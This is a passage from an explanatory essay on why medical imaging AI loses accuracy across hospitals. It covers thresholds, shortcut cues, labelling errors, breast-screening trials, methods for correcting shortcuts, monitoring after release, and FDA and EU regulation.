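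A badly placed threshold can make a model useless even when its AUROC stays high. Rafferty and Rajan chose thresholds on each training source and kept them fixed when testing on other sources, because hospitals can rarely adjust them. ResNet101 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.895 on PadChest, close to its 0.913 on ChestX-ray14. But its average specificity fell from 84% to 9%, and its sensitivity rose from 79% to 99%. The network still ranked the patients well, but it gave almost all of them scores above the old threshold. A higher threshold should correct much of this.

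A different mix of patients can also lower AUROC. Within ChestX-ray14, DenseNet161 scored 0.938 for patients aged 40–64 but 0.612 for those over 65. Patients over 65 made up 12% of the study's version of that dataset and 63% of PadChest. A hospital with mostly older patients could therefore get a much lower score even with the same scanners and labelling rules. Comparing patients of the same age would show how much of the drop is due to age.

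*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes isolating the effect of equipment by systematically varying the CT settings for a lung-nodule detector that is already in use. If the output changes with the settings while the patients' disease stays the same, the equipment is affecting the result.

Several causes usually act at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a way to divide a fall between changes in the inputs and changes in how the inputs relate to the labels. Suppose the error rate is 10% at the first hospital and 22% at the second. Researchers weight the patients at both hospitals so that they represent the same mix, drawn from the kinds of patient that both hospitals see. If the error rates are then 12% and 18%, the calculation is

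$$22 - 10 = (12 - 10) + (18 - 12) + (22 - 18)$$

The middle term, six points, comes from a change in how the inputs relate to the labels, and the other six points come from the different mix of patients. A new labelling rule would raise the middle term, but a shortcut that no longer accompanies the disease could raise it too, and we still need one of the direct checks to distinguish them.

The method also requires the hospitals' data to overlap. When a network can identify which hospital nearly every image came from, the raw images barely overlap, and researchers would have to match on something coarser, such as age and severity.

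Hospitals often have no labels for their new images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method for identifying dataset shift without labels, which combines the model's outputs with features from a separately trained network. In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method could tell whether the prevalence had changed, the images had changed, or both. It doesn't cover changes in the labelling rule.

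### When a steady score misleads

The program that detects only chest drains had an AUROC of 0.875 when drains appeared on 80% of pneumothorax images and 5% of the others. At a second hospital, where drains appear on 70% and 8% of these images, its AUROC would be 0.81. Published reviews commonly report drops of this size, so someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the program recognises pneumothorax at both hospitals. Scoring patients without drains separately would reveal the fault.

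Labelling errors can also carry over from one hospital to another. If the same program labels the images from two hospitals and makes the same kinds of mistake on 10% of each set, a network that has learned all of those mistakes could score 100% at both while being wrong about a tenth of the patients. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR carry this risk because they share a labeller, although external scores weren't high in Rafferty and Rajan's tests. Hospitals that use the same language model to read their reports would also be at risk. Relabelling a random sample of the external images would expose the problem.

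### Rebuilding the comparison groups

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, used a better design than the early COVID-19 studies. They trained ten published network architectures on X-rays from 25 British hospitals, then tested them in Leeds, which had supplied no training data, and in Granada, Spain. The labels came from swab tests, so the networks couldn't score higher by reproducing the errors of a program that extracts labels from radiology reports. The positive and negative training images came from the same national collection, although the researchers automatically counted X-rays from before 2019 as negative.

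The best network, XceptionNet, had an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out images from the training collection, 0.78 in Leeds and 0.71 in Granada. Many of the original papers on these designs had reported more than 0.90.

Leeds had also recorded whether some patients had another kind of pneumonia. Harkness and colleagues used these records to build two more test sets. The first left out everyone with another pneumonia, and the second counted every pneumonia as positive. A network that recognises only COVID-19 should score about the same on the first set as on the original test and worse on the second. A network that recognises pneumonia in general should improve on both. The table gives AUROCs for three of the networks.

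| Network | Original Leeds test | Other pneumonia left out | All pneumonia positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| SSL-AM | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| EcoVNet | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

EcoVNet improved on both, as a general pneumonia detector would. XceptionNet seems to have distinguished the diseases to some extent, but its rise to 0.88 suggests that it often classified other pneumonia as COVID-19. The comparison is imperfect because the rebuilt sets include only patients whose pneumonia status was recorded, and these patients may differ from the rest in other ways.

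XceptionNet's PPV rose from 0.34 to 0.98 when the researchers left out images of other pneumonia, mostly because prevalence was higher in the rebuilt set. About 16% of the original Leeds images were positive, and the published scores imply that about 88% of the rebuilt set were. At the original prevalence, the PPV would have been roughly 0.55.

In Granada, the network's sensitivity fell from 65% to 30%, while the published figures imply that its specificity rose from about 77% to 95%. The network was therefore marking a much smaller share of patients as positive, both with and without COVID-19, which suggests that a badly placed threshold was one cause. The smaller fall in AUROC, from 0.78 to 0.71, has several possible explanations. The Granada dataset counted an X-ray as positive only if a positive swab came within 24 hours, whereas the British window was six weeks. A radiologist could also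 see no sign of COVID-19 in 76 of Granada's 426 positive X-rays. XceptionNet missed 99% of those and 33% of the severe cases.

Harkness and colleagues acknowledge that the different labelling rules limit the comparison. The Leeds data include the timing of each swab, so rescoring those images under the 24-hour rule would help isolate the effect of the labelling difference. Leaving out the 76 X-rays with no visible signs would help isolate the effect of severity.

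Even this design didn't remove every shortcut. Heat maps for the Leeds images highlighted monitor wires, tubes and text as well as the lungs. In the training data, 83% of positive X-rays but only 65% of negative ones were taken from front to back, as hospitals do when a patient is too ill to stand. A program that detected only the direction of the beam would have an AUROC of 0.59 on those data, and it would probably still do better than chance at any hospital that X-rays its sickest patients in bed.

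## What this means for use on patients

The program described earlier, which detects only chest drains, would flag 80% of the pneumothoraces in its benchmark. In an emergency department it would flag almost none, because doctors there haven't yet put the drains in. If the department used it to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a patient with a collapsed lung would go to the back of the queue. Real networks detect more than the drain, so the harm should be smaller, but they also do worse on untreated patients.

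Other faults lead to different mistakes, and staff will notice some of them sooner than others.

| What the model does | How it can harm a patient | Whether staff are likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the treatment | It gives untreated disease a low score | Only if a doctor finds the disease anyway |
| Repeats omissions in reports | It misses findings that reports often leave out | Rarely, because the patient's own report may omit them too |
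| Detects the scanner | New equipment changes how many patients it flags | Quickly if it flags more, slowly if it flags fewer |
| Answers from the text | It describes a scan that failed to upload | Only if someone looks for the image |
| Scored well because of leaked test cases | It is less accurate than its published score | Gradually, as the errors add up |

False alarms are easier to notice than missed disease, because a false alarm sends the patient to a doctor who can check it, while nobody has a reason to question a normal result until the patient gets worse. A made-up normal result for a missing image, which the models in *Mirage* could produce, is hard to notice for the same reason. A radiologist who reads every image will catch some of these mistakes, but people tend to accept a computer's answer (automation bias).

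### A new scanner in British breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on past screens of 115,973 women from five services of Britain's National Health Service. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first of the two human readers. Its specificity was 94.3%, slightly below the reader's 95.2%.

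The sensitivities are low because the reference standard counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible at the time of screening. When the researchers counted only the cancers found by screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. A benchmark that labelled only those cancers would have left out the ones the human readers missed, and made the same AI look far better.

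The AI also behaved differently on different equipment. It recalled 6.3% of women whose mammograms came from an older scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer. (Recalling a woman means asking her back for more tests.)

The team then ran the AI on 9,266 new screens at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect anyone's care. At the two services involved, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at first, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. That is about 260 extra women in the first period, although in practice a panel would have reviewed these cases before recalling anyone. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The 10% rate was still more than five percentage points above the human reader's, although the team had aimed for a gap of at most two points.

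The AI's AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new screens, so it still ranked the women well and the threshold was the main problem. Kelly and colleagues blame newer scanners, changes in how the human readers worked and a different mix of patients over the eight years between the two sets of screens. The result shows how much a change of equipment can matter in practice, though it doesn't show that the AI treated the scanner as a sign of cancer.

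### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that imaging AI can help patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screen or within two years. The table also uses counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

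| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't show a reduction. It was designed to show that the AI group did at most 20% worse, and it met that goal narrowly. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 20%. Still, an earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, so matching the usual results would be a real benefit.

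The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the other group had 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. Even with 93 interval cancers in each group, sensitivity in the AI group would have been 78%.

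### The German nationwide study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, which used scanners from five manufacturers. The AI was made by Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. It tagged clearly normal mammograms and showed a warning if a radiologist judged a highly suspicious one to be normal. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

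The warning appeared on 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have caught some.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the group without AI contained more cancers to find. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported increase comes from the statistical correction for this habit. The researchers checked the correction with a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect. It showed a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%,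 so it can't rule out a fairly large bias.

About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always progress. Data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would help show how many of these diagnoses were useful. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years, but don't appear to have published those results yet.

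The study's counts also contain a possible sign of automation bias. Among mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when they read with the AI software and 0.23 per 1,000 when they read without it. This could mean that seeing the tag made them less careful, but the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI.

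Results from Denmark point the same way as the German ones. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, with AI, detection in the national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

### What cancer outcomes can and can't test

Counting cancers avoids most of the faults that inflate benchmark scores. Pathologists confirm each cancer from tissue, so a model can't score higher by predicting how a program misreads reports. Doctors diagnose interval cancers even if every reader missed them on the mammogram, so a model gains nothing by copying the readers' omissions. Leakage is unlikely, because the women had their mammograms after the developers trained the model. Vara updated its models three times during the German study, but used none of the study's data. Randomisation in MASAI should have spread hospitals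 and types of patient evenly between the groups, so neither could explain a large difference in outcome.

These studies largely avoid a problem with studies of past images, which can count an AI's correct detections as false alarms if nobody followed them up. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary, describes a review of 30,724 Norwegian examinations. The review estimated that AI could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. It may have this problem, because nobody had recalled the women whom only the AI found suspicious.

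Cancers found at screening are a weaker outcome measure than interval cancers, because doctors biopsy only women flagged at screening. A group with more biopsies tends to have more recorded cancers, including harmless ones.

Even a good trial leaves several things untested. It measures how the radiologists and the AI perform together, so radiologists who correct the AI's errors can hide its reliance on a shortcut. It also doesn't show which features the AI uses. The MASAI trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and it didn't record participants' race or ethnicity.

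A large trial can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose the AI works badly for 5% of women, perhaps those with an unusual type of implant. About four of the 82 interval cancers would normally occur in that group. If the AI doubled this to eight, the trial could miss the harm because an increase that small could easily arise by chance.

### Whether trials should have the last word

One view is that trials should decide whether doctors use an AI system, and that testing for cues is secondary. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, counts the MASAI trial's size, randomisation and real-world setting among its strengths. A woman benefits if screening finds her cancer in time, whatever the AI responded to. Doctors often use treatments before anyone knows how they work, and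 they prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before its mechanism was understood. Tests for cues also can't show how people will use a model. Only a study in real clinics could have revealed that German radiologists rejected just over half of the warnings they saw.

The opposing view is that no trial can cover every change of setting. Recruitment for MASAI began in April 2021 and its final results appeared in January 2026, by which time many hospitals will have bought new scanners and developers will have released new models. Nobody will repeat a trial of 100,000 women for each update. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a new scanner changes the images the AI receives, which can sharply increase recalls, as it did with Google's system.

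I think the second view is right about what happens after a trial, but it isn't a reason to skip the trial. Good results on tests for cues don't show that patients benefit. Those tests are most useful for deciding when a trial result no longer applies. If altering the marks a scanner leaves in an image changes the AI's output, a hospital should test the AI again before installing new equipment. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, also calls for continuous monitoring wherever AI is introduced, according to ecancer.

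### Repairing a model that fails

The right fix depends on the problem. If test cases leaked into training, developers need to split the data again, retrain the model and replace the published score. If the labels are wrong, they need better labels. A shortcut is harder to fix because the cue is in the images themselves. The best solution is to collect images in which the cue doesn't predict the label, such as X-rays taken before treatment. If they can't, developers can change how the model learns.

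Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways to do this. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, using training data in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. Another was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, with an artificial filter as the cue. They tested three main approaches:

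- Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.
- Adversarial training, the approach behind Zhang's adapter for pathology models, makes the cue hard to predict from the network's features.
- Feature disentanglement divides the features into one part for the disease, *z*<sub>1</sub>, and one for the cue, *z*<sub>2</sub>, and penalises any dependence between them.

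For disentanglement, the network minimises

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where *D* measures how dependent the two parts are and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for *D* is distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent. Another is an estimate of mutual information, the amount that one part reveals about the other. The table gives AUROCs on the original test images and on a set in which the link between cue and disease was the reverse of that in training.

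| Training method | Chest, original | Chest, reversed | Retina, original | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

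The ordinary network scored 0.99 on the original retinal test images because they didn't contain the filter. Its fault showed only when the filter was present. On chest X-rays, rebalancing alone solved most of the problem, and adding distance correlation made almost no difference. On retinal images, combining the two did better than rebalancing alone, although the results for rebalancing alone varied considerably between training runs. The mutual information method worked well on both types of image, but took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with three minutes for the combination.

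These methods need a record of the cue for each training image. Rebalancing also needs some images in which the cue appears without its usual label, and the early COVID-19 datasets that took each label from a separate source had no such images. Müller and Berens add that controlling one cue doesn't rule out others, and a network may switch to a different one.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, propose a method that doesn't require a record of the cue for every image. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the cue. They then train a "student" network on the full dataset, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions in the final answer and at intermediate layers. Training one network to imitate another in this way is called distillation.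 In many of their experiments, the student did about as well as a network trained only on unbiased data, even on images from other sources. But someone still has to choose the teacher's images, and the student could learn any cue that person overlooks.

### Monitoring after release

Hospitals can monitor a model's inputs, its outputs and patients' later outcomes. Recording the scanner and software version takes little effort and shows when conditions have changed. The share of patients the model flags is available immediately, so Kelly and colleagues used it to reset their threshold.

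A rise in missed disease takes much longer to detect than a rise in recalls. If an AI's recall rate rises from 5% to 10%, data on about 200 women are enough to detect the change four times out of five. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% with the same reliability, about 85 cancers are needed. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening more than 10,000 women and then waiting for their diagnoses. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking sensitivity in one subgroup, such as an ethnic group, requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, but their live test included 73 in total.

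Radiologists could find misses sooner by rereading a random sample of the images that the AI cleared, but this works best for common diseases. In the German study, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. Rereading 10,000 of these would find about two cancers. For rare diseases, hospitals need to link the AI's results to later diagnoses, and group them by scanner and software version so that they can detect a fault that affects only one scanner or version.

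Developers also need a way to act on what they find. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on certain future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. The agency published its final guidance on this, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device that falls within the plan doesn't need a further submission if the device remains safe and effective. Such a plan could presumably cover resetting the threshold for a new scanner.

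### What regulators and journals ask for

The FDA's main advice on testing is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is non-binding and was still a draft in July 2026. An FDA agenda lists the final version among its lower-priority topics. The draft warns that shortcuts can lead to "seemingly accurate (but misleading) predictions", for example when every diseased patient in a dataset was imaged on the same instrument or with a ruler in the picture. It adds that such cues are particularly hard to find when the test data contain them too.

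The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how much the clinicians who set it disagreed. It also asks whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from different hospitals. It recommends reporting performance by patient group, disease severity, site and equipment. MedTech Dive reports that the draft also recommends a plan for monitoring devices after release.

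In the European Union, the AI Act will add to existing medical device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk, except for a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves. Makers of high-risk systems must use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible and check the data for bias. They must also provide for human oversight, show that the system is accurate and robust, and monitor it after release. Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) notes that the Act covers data quality and bias more explicitly than device law does.

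These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law, including medical devices. The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had argued for applying the requirements through device law alone, but lawmakers kept both sets of rules.

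Many journals also ask researchers to follow reporting checklists. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models. Like CLAIM, they include items on the data, the reference standard and how researchers tested the model. CLAIM also includes items on whether any patients appear in both the training and test sets, and on analysis of the model's errors. But a checklist governs what a paper reports, so a study with no external validation can still comply if the paper makes that clear.

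The regulators and the checklists therefore cover several of the checks in earlier sections, including independent test data, disagreement between readers and results by scanner. They don't appear to specifically cover negative controls, edited images or counts of the label errors that a model repeats. A pneumothorax detector could probably satisfy them all without anyone comparing its performance on patients with and without chest drains.
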